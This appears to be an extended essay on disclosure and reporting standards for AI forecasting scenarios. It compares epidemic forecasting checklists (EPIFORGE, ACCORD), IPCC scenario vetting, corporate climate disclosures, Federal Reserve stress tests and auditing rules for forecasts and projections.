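*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a checklist developed through a Delphi process, in which experts vote in several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds. A steering committee of six drafted 20 items and invited 69 experts, of whom 46 took part. Between September and December 2019, the experts rated the importance of each item from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email and could add new items in the first two.

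The committee kept items with a mean score of 8 or more, dropped those below 5, and discussed those from 5 to 7 at a meeting in January 2020. The published rule doesn't mention scores between 7 and 8, perhaps because of rounding. The final checklist has 19 items, and an appendix lists suggestions the panel voted out. Scenario authors could publish their rejected storylines in the same way.

| Part of the checklist | What authors report |
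|---|---|
| Description and goals (items 1–4) | That the study is a forecast or prediction, in the title or abstract; its purpose and targets; its methods; whether they made the forecast before or after the events |
| Data (5–7) | Where the data came from; the data themselves, or a reason for withholding them; how they processed the data |
| Model (8–9) | The type of model and its assumptions; the code, or a reason for withholding it |
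| Evaluation (10–14) | How they validated the model; how they measured accuracy; a comparison with a benchmark; the forecast horizon and the reason for its length; the uncertainty |
| Use of the results (15–19) | A summary in plain language; a time-stamped version number; weaknesses; implications for public health; how well the results apply to other populations |

A target under item 2 is a specific observable outcome, such as the number of new cases two weeks ahead or the week an outbreak peaks. Epidemic forecasters have an advantage because health agencies often count cases whether or not anyone has made a forecast. AI scenario writers may have to write the resolution criteria first and may then find that nobody collects the data.

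Item 8 requires authors to state and justify the model's assumptions, which in an ongoing epidemic include assumptions about current and future interventions. A forecast of hospital admissions is hard to interpret if readers don't know whether it assumes a lockdown. Similarly, readers of an AI forecast need to know whether it assumes that governments will slow AI down.

For the evaluation items, authors explain how they tested the model, preferably on data they hadn't used to build it. They also justify their measure of accuracy and, where possible, compare the model with a simpler one, such as a seasonal average. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a complicated model predicts next week's cases any better than a rule that repeats this week's number, and it may not. Someone forecasting AI progress could compare a model's predictions for next year's task horizon with a simple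 extrapolation of the trend. Neither method can be tested on the arrival of AGI, because there are no past cases.

Item 13 is stricter than its counterpart in the energy checklist because it requires authors to justify the length of the forecast horizon. Pollett and colleagues want to prevent readers from misjudging a model's accuracy, since a model that forecasts well two weeks ahead may do poorly over a longer period. They also recommend a time-stamped version of the results, so that readers can check that a forecast was made before the events it predicted.

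EPIFORGE is meant for forecasts of what will happen, so its checklist items would fit predictive AI scenarios best. Pollett and colleagues treat "what if" studies as a different kind of research but think many of the items may be useful there too.

Journals could make EPIFORGE compulsory, and Pollett and colleagues encourage them to adopt it. Some forecasters already use it. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, for example, follows the guideline and comes with all its data and code. But in *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, a survey of European modellers, teams had published their code for only 31 of 66 pandemic studies carried out between March 2020 and March 2022. Much of that work was finished before EPIFORGE appeared in October 2021, so the survey can't show whether the guideline helped.

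### ACCORD for expert panels

An AI scenario may depend on a workshop or an expert panel as much as on a model. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items for reporting how a panel reached agreement. It covers Delphi studies and simpler methods such as meetings with a vote.

The checklist is based on a systematic review of how consensus studies fall short, followed by a Delphi process. Of the 133 people invited, 72 agreed to take part and 51 completed the third and last round. An item entered the checklist only if at least 80% of voters agreed on it and that agreement held over at least two rounds.

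The steering committee made one exception. An item on the role of patients and the public received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third, so it failed. The committee, whose members hadn't voted in the Delphi rounds, unanimously restored it because patients' participation is essential in some kinds of study. Gattrell and colleagues published the votes and their reasons, so readers can decide whether they agree with overruling the panel.

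For a panel-based AI scenario, the most useful items cover who took part and what changed during the process. Authors report who selected the panellists and by what criteria, how they recruited them, how many responded at each step, whether answers were anonymous, what feedback panellists received, and whether the organisers could vote. Under item R5, they also list everything they modified or removed, and say when and why.

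R5 comes closer than any item in the other two checklists to requiring a record of discarded storylines. If the Centre for Future Generations had followed R5, readers would know why the team dropped each storyline it left out.

ACCORD also has an item on conflicts of interest, both among panellists and among the people running the study. This matters for AI panels because employees of AI companies may own shares that gain value when investors expect fast progress, and some researchers depend on funders who worry about AI risk. Readers should know about these interests, even though they don't make a forecast wrong.

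The item on the definition of consensus fits AI forecasting less well. Forecasters don't have to agree the way a medical panel must before it can recommend a treatment, and their disagreements can be informative. When work on *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were far apart, and a single agreed date would have hidden that gap. Instead of defining consensus, authors should say how they combined the individual forecasts and publish the spread.

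Gattrell and colleagues say they didn't intend ACCORD for research outside health. The later *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* is less strict and suggests that researchers in related fields, such as social and educational sciences, may also find the checklist useful. DELPHISTAR, a 38-item guideline for the health and social sciences presented in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, is a closer fit for an AI panel that uses the Delphi method. Its developers invited 1,072 experts, but only 91 completed the first round. They kept items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 out of 7. The item that ACCORD's committee restored, with 76% in its last vote, might have passed under a similar 75% threshold. The comparison is loose because the two panels voted on different scales, but it shows why authors should fix and justify their threshold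 before anyone votes.

According to the Peer Review Congress, *BMJ Open*, the *British Journal of Dermatology* and the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* had made ACCORD compulsory for consensus studies by January 2025, and three other journals encouraged its use. In *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods*, the editor of *Pragmatic and Observational Research*, one of the journals that encouraged ACCORD, "strongly encourages" authors to use the checklist. In November 2025, *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* still considered ACCORD and DELPHISTAR too new to know how widely researchers would adopt them.

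### Whether checklists improve reporting

Pollett and colleagues write that reporting in medicine has demonstrably improved where journals made checklists compulsory. They give no figures, but one study they cite compares clinical trial reports from 2000 and 2006. A comparison over time is convincing only if it includes a control group, because reporting may improve for other reasons. As an invented example, suppose authors in journals that adopt a checklist go from reporting 50% of the items to 65%, while authors elsewhere go from 50% to 60%. The best estimate of the checklist's effect is then 5 percentage points, although a simple before-and-after comparison would give 15.

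Several reviewers have also measured how much authors report under TRIPOD, a checklist for medical prediction models, a field fairly close to forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings* found that studies reported a median of only 48% of the relevant items, although TRIPOD was several years old when the pandemic began. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026) found overall adherence of 78.7%. The two reviews covered different kinds of study and the first used a modified checklist, so the higher figure doesn't show that reporting improved.

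*Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* reviewed more than 100 studies and found only nine whose authors stated that they followed the TRIPOD checklist. Those nine scored between 16 and 19 out of 20, and the reviewers considered their reporting generally better than that of the others. The median checklist item appeared in 77% of all the studies. The checklist may have caused the difference, but careful authors may also be more likely to use one and might have reported well without it.

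These results give some support to the objection that authors tick boxes without giving readers much substance. In the review of aortic dissection, every study discussed its limitations, but only 27.5% presented their full prediction model and 30% explained how to use it. Publishing a full model takes more effort than writing a general paragraph about limitations, and it lets other people find mistakes in the model.

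Overall scores can hide such omissions. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease risk, turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria worth up to two points each and rated any study with more than 15 points "very high". A study could score zero on the criterion its readers most needed and still get the top rating, with 16 points from the other eight. Gaps in validation, for instance, are common. In *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, only 3 of the 19 studies that forecast disease in whole populations explicitly tested their models on a later period than the one used to build them.

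The page-number column in the energy checklist is open to the same abuse. An author could enter page 12 under "uncertainty communication" when the only relevant sentence there is a remark that AI progress is uncertain. It would be better to write the answer in the checklist itself. An entry such as "Last year covered: 2032, because the ministry that paid for the work plans six years ahead" takes one line, and a reader can judge it immediately. An outsider could also fill in a second copy from the published text alone. If the outsider can't answer a question that the authors can, the authors need to explain that point better.

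Better evidence may come from Delphi studies. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* (2025) rated the reliability of 86 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine as good for 9, fair for 65 and poor for 12. It also used DELPHISTAR to score how completely they reported their methods. The new guidelines are recent, so reviewers could repeat the review in a few years to see whether studies that used them improved more than the rest.

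The evidence so far that checklists improve reporting is encouraging but weak. Someone writing an AI scenario needn't wait for more evidence before using one, because answering a page of questions takes little work compared with writing the scenario. But a completed checklist should increase people's confidence in the forecast only if the answers give them good reason to be more confident.

### What carries over to AI scenarios

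An author could complete all three checklists without revealing whether a story's date is a mode or a median, which details are claims and which are placeholders, or whether the story came before the model. A checklist for AI scenarios needs new items for these disclosures. The table covers the existing items.

| Existing item | Does it carry over? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, funding and conflicts of interest (energy 1–2, ACCORD O2–O3) | Yes | AI companies and groups that campaign about AI both have a stake in what readers believe |
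| Label in the title or abstract (EPIFORGE 1) | Yes, with more options | Readers need to know whether the scenario is predictive, exploratory or normative |
| Forecast targets (EPIFORGE 2) | Yes, for claims | Each target needs resolution criteria, because there may be no official statistic |
| Storyline, method and normative assumptions (energy 8) | Yes, with an addition | Authors should add the storylines they discarded |
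| Time horizon, time step and region (energy 10, EPIFORGE 13) | Yes | Authors should give a reason for the time step as well as for the horizon |
| Assumed interventions (EPIFORGE 8) | Yes | A date can change a lot if governments slow AI down |
| Data and code, or a reason for withholding them (EPIFORGE 6 and 9) | Only if there is a model | A storyline from a workshop has no code, but its authors can publish notes |
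| Validation and accuracy (energy 15, EPIFORGE 10–11) | In part | Authors can run a backcast and score short-term claims, but can't test a model on past arrivals of AGI |
| Comparison with other models (energy 18, EPIFORGE 12) | Yes, with care | Two AI forecasts may share authors, data or assumptions |
| Link from results to advice (energy 19) | Yes | A set chosen for variety can't show that an outcome is unlikely |
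| Time-stamped version (EPIFORGE 16) | Yes | Authors can change an online scenario after publication |
| Selection of the panel, response rates and removed items (ACCORD M3–M4, R3, R5) | Yes, if there is a panel | The same record can cover workshops and tabletop exercises |
| Definition of consensus (ACCORD M12) | Usually not | Authors should report how they combined forecasts and how far these differed |
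| Processing of input data (energy 5 and 9, EPIFORGE 7) | Yes, but the entry is often short | The main risk may be a change of units, such as from working time to calendar time |
| Role of patients and carers (ACCORD M5) | Not in this form | The nearest equivalent is the role of people whose jobs or safety the scenario concerns |
| Application to other populations (EPIFORGE 19) | Only for local effects | Findings about jobs in one country may not hold in another, but the first arrival of AGI happens only once |

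## Disclosure rules for climate and financial scenarios

Authors lose little by ignoring a checklist, except in the few journals that require one. But in climate research, company reporting, bank supervision and auditing, somebody can usually withhold something the author wants, such as a place in an official assessment or an auditor's signature. These fields also have decades of experience with scenarios, and people writing AI scenarios could avoid some of their mistakes.

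### How climate researchers turn a storyline into numbers

Many climate scenarios start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies could develop up to 2100. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024) summarises the third as one in which nationalism and regional conflict return, and investment in education and technology declines. The other four describe a sustainable world, a continuation of current trends, growing inequality, and development powered by fossil fuels.

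Each storyline comes with figures for every country's population, urbanisation and GDP, according to *European Energy Vision 2060* (2025). *Probabilistic Scenario-Based Assessment of National Food Security Risks* (2023) notes that the first storyline describes life expectancy in high-fertility countries only as "high", so somebody has to judge how many years that means. Several research institutes then feed the figures into their own integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the energy system to emissions. Readers can compare the results to see how much depends on the storyline and how much on the model.

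Readers can identify two of the choices behind a scenario from its name. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) gives the example of SSP1-19, which combines the first storyline with a policy target. The target limits radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, to about 1.9 watts per square metre in 2100. Because storyline and target vary separately, readers can compare one target in two societies or two targets in the same society.

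AI scenarios usually mix policy with assumptions about AI progress. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, a treaty and the automation of AI research are both part of the storyline, so readers can't easily tell which of these caused a difference between two scenarios. An author could write the same storyline about fast AI progress twice, with and without a licensing law, and use names that show what changed, such as "Fast, licensed" and "Fast, unlicensed".

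### What the IPCC's scenario database checked

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, assesses climate research for governments. For its Sixth Assessment Report, it invited modelling teams to submit scenarios to a public database. The call stayed open for 22 months, until July 2021, according to IIASA (2022), the research institute that hosts the database. Teams used a common data template, and each scenario had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or in a report that the IPCC accepted as evidence. The full database has 3,131 scenarios, including national and sectoral ones. The global scenarios went through two further steps:

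| Global scenarios that | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported at least one global emissions or energy variable covering several sectors | 2,266 |
| Also matched recent history closely enough | 1,686 |
| Also ran to 2100 with enough emissions data to estimate warming | 1,202 |

The IPCC also gives a total of 2,425 submissions in the final draft of its annex. This total presumably includes scenarios with too little reported data to count in the first row.

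The IPCC checked scenarios against history by comparing their values for recent years with measured ones. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2019, for instance, had to be within 20% of 37,646 million tonnes. Solar and wind electricity in 2020 had to be within 50% of 8.51 exajoules, and 377 scenarios failed this test, more than failed any other. The 580 rejected scenarios had 1,084 failures across the eight tests, so many failed more than one. The IPCC's writing team set the thresholds by expert judgement (Kikstra et al., 2022, *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*).

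The IPCC rejected scenarios only for getting the past wrong. It kept scenarios with doubtful values for later years, such as the capture of more than 2,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, but flagged those values to its authors. Keeping these scenarios seems right, because people write scenarios partly to explore disagreements about the future.

A similar test for AI scenarios could compare their starting values for revenue, computing power and task horizon with published figures. It would work less well for uplift, which outsiders can't observe and which the *AI 2027* team itself at first overestimated.

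The IPCC's test also had a loophole, because a scenario had to pass only the tests for variables it reported. Of the 2,266 scenarios, 430 gave no usable figure for solar and wind electricity, so they couldn't fail the test that other scenarios failed most often. I know of no evidence that anyone left out a figure for this reason, but checking only reported variables makes it easier to pass by reporting less. A newer database, the Scenario Compass, closes a similar gap for one variable. Many scenarios, especially older ones, don't report how much carbon dioxide they store underground, so the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the association of modelling teams that runs the database, applies the same limits to the total amount they capture.

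Passing the tests doesn't make a scenario likely, and the IPCC warns that the collection "is not a statistical sample". One project, ENGAGE, supplied 591 (49%) of the 1,202 scenarios that have a warming estimate. A claim about what "half of the IPCC's scenarios show" may therefore mainly reflect how one project designed its study.

The IPCC won't rely on a single database for its Seventh Assessment Report. Its *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, written for one chapter of the report, asks researchers to archive their data with units and background information, preferably in the common template. It also invites qualitative scenarios through a separate survey. Submissions could be considered for the chapter's first draft until 29 September 2026, and later ones will have to wait for the second draft in 2027.

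The IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* asks for scenarios that come from a formal quantitative model and extend to at least 2040.

The IAMC also publishes its reasons for including each test and for setting its threshold. For example, a scenario may match either the 2020 figure or the 2018–2022 average, because the pandemic distorted energy use in 2020. The IAMC also records exceptions. The reported solar capacity in several older models was far too low for the solar power generated, so the IAMC reduced the resulting warnings from "high" to "medium" concern where generation was plausible, and linked to the code.

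No law requires modelling teams to do any of this. Teams take part because they want the IPCC to use their work, although submitting a scenario doesn't guarantee that it will. AI scenario authors have no comparable incentive. A government that keeps a shared set of scenarios, as Britain's does, could create a small incentive by considering outside scenarios only if they come with a completed template.

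### Whether climate scenarios should carry probabilities

The IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if the experts won't estimate the probabilities, people who know less will guess them.

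Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities suit physical quantities better than human choices. Scientists can measure how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but emissions in 2100 depend on political decisions that nobody has made yet. Grübler and Nakicenovic also worried that labeling one figure most likely would draw attention away from the others.

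I think both sides were right about different readers. Suppose that the chance of more than 3°C of warming is 5% with strict global climate policy and 40% with weak policy (both numbers are invented). A group of large governments choosing between the two policies can compare 5% with 40%. It doesn't need an expert to estimate how likely it is to act. But a coastal city planning a sea wall can't choose the world's climate policy. If it considers strict and weak policy equally likely, its chance of more than 3°C is

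$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 22.5\%$

If the city gives weak policy an 80% chance, the result is 33%. A city that refuses to estimate this probability still has to choose a wall height, and its choice will imply a probability.

Readers of AI scenarios include the American and Chinese governments, which can decide whether to sign an AI treaty, and a small country's education ministry, which can only prepare for their decision. An author can help both kinds of reader by giving the probability of each outcome with and without a treaty, and separately estimating how likely the treaty is.

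*Probabilistic Scenario-Based Assessment of National Food Security Risks* has since offered a partial compromise by giving a probability distribution for population under each SSP, which doesn't require a view on which SSP is most likely. AI forecasters who refuse to rank their storylines could still give a probability distribution for the dates within each one.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

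A label can make a scenario seem likely even when the scenario has no stated probability. RCP8.5 is a high-emissions pathway with a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, and SSP5-8.5 is its successor. Many studies of climate impacts used these pathways, and many described them as "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean what happens if nobody does anything new.

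Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that RCP8.5 was a high-end case that looked increasingly implausible, partly because it required a large expansion of coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in another journal that total emissions since 2005 had closely followed RCP8.5, and that it remained useful for studying risks up to mid-century. Other defenders pointed out that warming could make soils and forests release carbon, so atmospheric carbon could reach high concentrations even with lower human emissions.

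Another reason climate physicists use an extreme pathway is that strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. *Amplified Summer Wind Stilling and Land Warming Compound Energy Risks* (2024) analyses SSP5-8.5 for this reason and adds that using it doesn't imply it is one of the most likely scenarios.

These reasons justify studying RCP8.5 but do little to justify calling it business as usual. The most relevant is its match with past emissions, but that is weak evidence about 2100 because emissions pathways differ much less in their first fifteen years than later.

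In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues presented the emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. The new set has seven scenarios, and the highest is lower than before, according to PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios*. The political scientist Roger Pielke, a longstanding critic of how researchers used the old pathway, notes that the new high scenario is exploratory and not a reference. Under that scenario, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

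Many people took the change as an admission of error. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote a post by President Trump claiming that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" GB News ran a similar headline, *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*, although the article quotes the scientists' reasons.

If governments adopt climate policies and emissions then fall below those in a scenario without such policies, the scenario wasn't a failed forecast. But people who had read for years that RCP8.5 was business as usual could reasonably think that scientists had expected it to happen. Readers could likewise mistake an AI scenario about an uncontrolled race for a failed forecast if governments intervene.

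*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a paper from July 2026, still applies "business as usual" to the baseline versions of all five SSPs. Five different futures can't all be the most likely one, so the phrase must mean something like "no additional climate policy". Writers of AI scenarios who mean "no new AI laws" should write that instead of "baseline" or "current path".

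Disclosure rules also can't control what later users write. RCP8.5 spread through data files that thousands of researchers downloaded, often without reading the papers behind them. The author of an AI scenario with downloadable figures should therefore put a warning in the file itself, such as "high-end case; not our forecast", and say what evidence would make them withdraw the scenario.

### Climate scenarios in company reports

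Investors want to know whether a company could cope with climate change and with policies against it. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes international standards for reporting such risks. Its *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2024. The ISSB's December 2025 amendments to the standard concern greenhouse gas emissions, not scenarios.

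Under paragraph 22, a company has to use scenarios to assess its resilience and disclose how it did so. This table shows the main items, with answers from an invented operator of data centres:

| What the company discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| Which scenarios it used, and their sources | Two published by an energy agency: early emissions cuts, and no new climate policy |
| Why they are relevant | The first raises our electricity costs, and the second makes cooling harder |
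| Whether the set is diverse | Yes, one involves mainly policy risk and the other mainly physical risk |
| Whether one scenario matches the latest international climate agreement | Yes, the first |
| Time horizons | 2030 and 2040 |
| Scope of operations | All twelve sites, but no suppliers |
| Key assumptions | Carbon prices, economic growth, local water supply, the electricity mix and cooling technology |
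| When it did the analysis | Financial year 2025 |

A company can answer "no" to the question about the climate agreement and still comply with the standard, but investors can see that it hasn't used a scenario aligned with the agreement. An AI scenario set could include a similar question, such as "Does any scenario describe AI progress stalling?"

Companies must also explain how they define short, medium and long term and how these periods relate to their own planning. This gives readers part of the explanation that the energy-scenario checklist leaves out about the time horizon. The standard doesn't require companies to give the probability of each scenario.

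A company has to reassess its resilience every year, but it can wait until it renews its strategy, perhaps every three to five years, to redo its scenario analysis. Its 2028 report could therefore use scenarios from 2025, and readers would know this only from the last row of the table.

A company without the necessary skills may start with written narratives, while one with high exposure and enough resources has to use more advanced, quantitative methods. The board made a narrative the minimum in November 2022, after companies and others worried about the difficulty of scenario analysis, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. Disclosure rules for AI scenarios could also vary with resources, so that a blogger could reasonably skip the sensitivity tests that readers should expect from a government.

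Much of this comes from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended in 2017 that companies describe how their strategies would hold up in different climate scenarios. The IFRS Foundation's *Using scenario analysis to assess climate resilience* traces the standard's guidance to documents that the TCFD published in 2017 and 2020. The ISSB may extend the list to nature-related scenarios. Its *Supplement to AP3A*, a staff paper from May 2026, sets out the same requirements as background for possible rules.

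The ISSB can't penalize anyone for not following its standard. Companies have to follow it only where a law, regulator or stock exchange requires it, though a company that claims to follow it voluntarily must also meet its terms.

No figure seems to be available yet for how many companies comply with paragraph 22. A November 2024 review by the IFRS Foundation covered the older TCFD recommendations, most of which don't concern scenarios. It found that 82% of the companies it examined made at least one of the 11 recommended disclosures for the 2023 financial year, but only 2–3% made all of them.

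### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Every year the US Federal Reserve checks whether large banks could survive a severe recession and keep lending. It writes a hypothetical scenario, uses its models to estimate each bank's losses, and bases capital requirements partly on the results. In the 2026 scenario, which it applies to 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve emphasises that its scenarios are not forecasts, as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports.

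For years the Federal Reserve published its stress test scenarios but only partial descriptions of its models. In 2024 several business groups sued, claiming that this secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that the board voted six to one in October 2025 to propose a more open process. The board would publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. It would also invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any important change to the models before using them.

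The Federal Reserve (2025) also proposes adding guides for more of the scenario's variables. A guide is a published rule for choosing a value, such as how far house prices should fall. Guides give the board less freedom to make one year's test unusually harsh or mild. Someone writing AI scenarios could also adopt a guide, such as "each scenario includes one supply shock as large as the worst of the past twenty years", and apply it to every edition.

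The Federal Reserve Board finalised the 2026 scenarios on 4 February and published them with the supporting models, data and its responses to comments on the draft. It decided to keep existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first correct the models in response to public comments (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). The permanent disclosure rules were still open for comment that month, and Hintze (2026) describes continuing disputes over their principles and details.

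The main argument against full disclosure is that banks could choose their holdings to do well on the test. Suppose the model predicts losses of 8% on one kind of loan and 5% on another, although the two are equally risky. A bank with $10 billion of the first kind could switch to the second and reduce its predicted losses from $800 million to $500 million without reducing its actual risk. If many banks did the same, they would all own the same kind of loan, and a single shock could hurt all of them at once. The Federal Reserve long gave reasons like these for withholding details.

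Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a model they haven't seen, and banks complained that the opaque models made their requirements volatile and sometimes unfair. I think the best compromise is to publish the models but base each test on the loans a bank held before it saw that year's scenario. Banks could still adapt over several years, so the board would have to keep checking whether loans that look safe in its models are actually safe.

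Most AI scenarios don't have this problem, because companies gain little by making a forecast come out wrong. That would change if a law used a scenario's thresholds. If a company needed a licence once its model's task horizon passed 100 hours, it could refuse to have the model tested or train it to score just below the limit. Authors should still publish the threshold, but pair it with a second measure that the company doesn't control.

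The law requires large banks to take the stress test, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. But the Federal Reserve wrote the scenarios and models, and a lawsuit pushed it to open them to public scrutiny. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

### Forecasts and projections in accounting

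Companies that want to borrow or sell shares often publish estimates of future profits, and they may ask an auditor to examine these estimates. The international standard for such examinations is ISAE 3400, which appears in the 2021 handbook of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The blog post *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023) gives the standard's definitions of a forecast and a projection. A forecast is based on events and actions that management expects. A projection is based on hypothetical assumptions, which management doesn't necessarily expect to come true, or on a mixture of hypothetical and expected ones.

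Suppose a bakery plans to open a second shop and expects it to sell 400 loaves a day. Its estimate of next year's profit is a forecast. If the bakery hasn't decided to open the shop but wants to show a lender what would happen if it did, the same calculation is a projection. The profit could be identical in both cases, so a lender who saw only the figure couldn't tell whether it was a forecast or a projection.

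Under ISAE 3400, the company also has to show which assumptions are best estimates and which are hypothetical. The auditor examines whether the best estimates are reasonable and whether the calculation follows from the assumptions, but gives no opinion on whether the company will make the profit. Evidence can't show that a hypothetical assumption will come true, but the auditor can check that it isn't clearly unrealistic and that the company has included its consequences. For instance, if the bakery assumes a second shop, it also has to include a second rent.

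Australia has a more detailed standard. The AUASB's *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2012) covers forecasts and projections in documents that invite people to invest. A later version, *ASAE 3450*, has separate requirements for projections.

Companies accept these rules because investors and lenders trust an estimate more when it comes with an auditor's report. Auditors have reason to be strict because signing off on a misleading document can lead to professional discipline or a lawsuit. AI scenarios have reviewers, but none who sign off on them and face such penalties. A funder could pay an outsider to check whether a scenario's dates follow from its stated assumptions, without judging whether the dates are right, and publish the result.

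Under the accounting definitions, the race ending of *AI 2027* was a forecast when it was published, because its authors thought it was the more likely of the two endings. The dates the AI Futures Project has published since its 2026 update are projections, because they assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, whether or not the team expects governments to allow that.

The word "projection" could confuse readers, because many people use it for any extrapolated trend. Labelling each assumption avoids the problem. For example, an author might write:

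> We expect computing power to keep growing at its current rate until 2029 (best estimate). We assume that no government restricts AI development (hypothetical; we think some restriction before 2029 is more likely than not). On these assumptions, AGI arrives in 2030.

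## Comparing scenarios from different studies

In the earlier example, one study dates full automation of coding to 2029 and another to 2034. To tell whether the studies really disagree about AI, a reader has to align them on five points, each of which requires information that the studies may not disclose.

| Align | Question to ask | What blocks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Do both dates refer to the same event? | No resolution criteria |
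| Conditions | Do both allow for new laws, wars or a fall in investment? | No statement of what the forecast assumes |
| Statistic | Are both dates medians, and whose? | A single date without a label |
| Information cut-off | Could both have used the same evidence? | Only a publication date |
| Horizon | Do both count the cases in which the event comes very late or never? | No probability for the period after the last year covered |

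Here is how this might work for the two studies, with invented figures:

| After aligning | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dates as published) | 2029 | 2034 |
| Outcome: the leading AI company, not half of all software firms | 2029 | 2032 |
| Conditions: no new AI laws | 2029 | 2031 |
| Statistic: median year, not modal year | 2031 | 2031 |
| Cut-off: evidence up to September 2026 | 2031 | 2030 |
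| Horizon: all cases, not just those before 2050 | 2032 | 2030 |

The second study's forecast for automated coding is two years earlier than the first's, although it seemed to be five years later. Forecasts can also appear to agree when they don't, for example if both are 2030 but one is a mode and the other a median.

The reader can fill in this table only if the studies include the necessary figures. For the third row, the second study has to give a median for the leading company without new laws. Focusing on the leading company brings the date forward by two years and removing the laws brings it forward by one, but the reader can't simply add these effects, because the laws might affect the leading company more than other firms. If a figure is missing, the reader should report the remaining gap as unexplained, because only the gap left after all five steps is disagreement about the world.

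### How much definitions explain

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues use only public material to compare expert surveys, prediction platforms, extrapolated trends and models based on computing power. They list eight definitions of AGI, from doing most economically valuable work to changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Forecasters often confuse three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. The delay for AI could be much shorter, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

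Even careful reviewers can mix up definitions. Sarma and colleagues correctly describe high-level machine intelligence in the surveys of AI authors as machines outperforming humans at every task. But when they discuss the 69-year gap between one survey's two dates, they use an older survey's definition, which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. A reader who relied on that passage would think the surveyed researchers had given dates for a much easier achievement.

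Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They don't estimate how much of the disagreement definitions explain, and their review wasn't systematic, so their conclusion is an informed judgement.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The experts had the same question and deadline, so most of this difference is probably real disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about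 half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

A reader can avoid many problems of aligning different studies by comparing a study with its own earlier edition. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI authors, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues find a similar shift in prediction platforms and computing models, and consider this agreement a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods are probably less independent than they suggest, since forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new AI models.

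Sarma and colleagues also want several institutions in universities, government and civil society, independent of the organisations the forecasts are about, to validate the most influential forecasting models. These institutions would challenge a model's core assumptions, publish sensitivity tests and compare its predictions with events. They could also run two models with the same definition and cut-off, which would save readers much of the work of aligning them.

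### One set of scenarios for many teams

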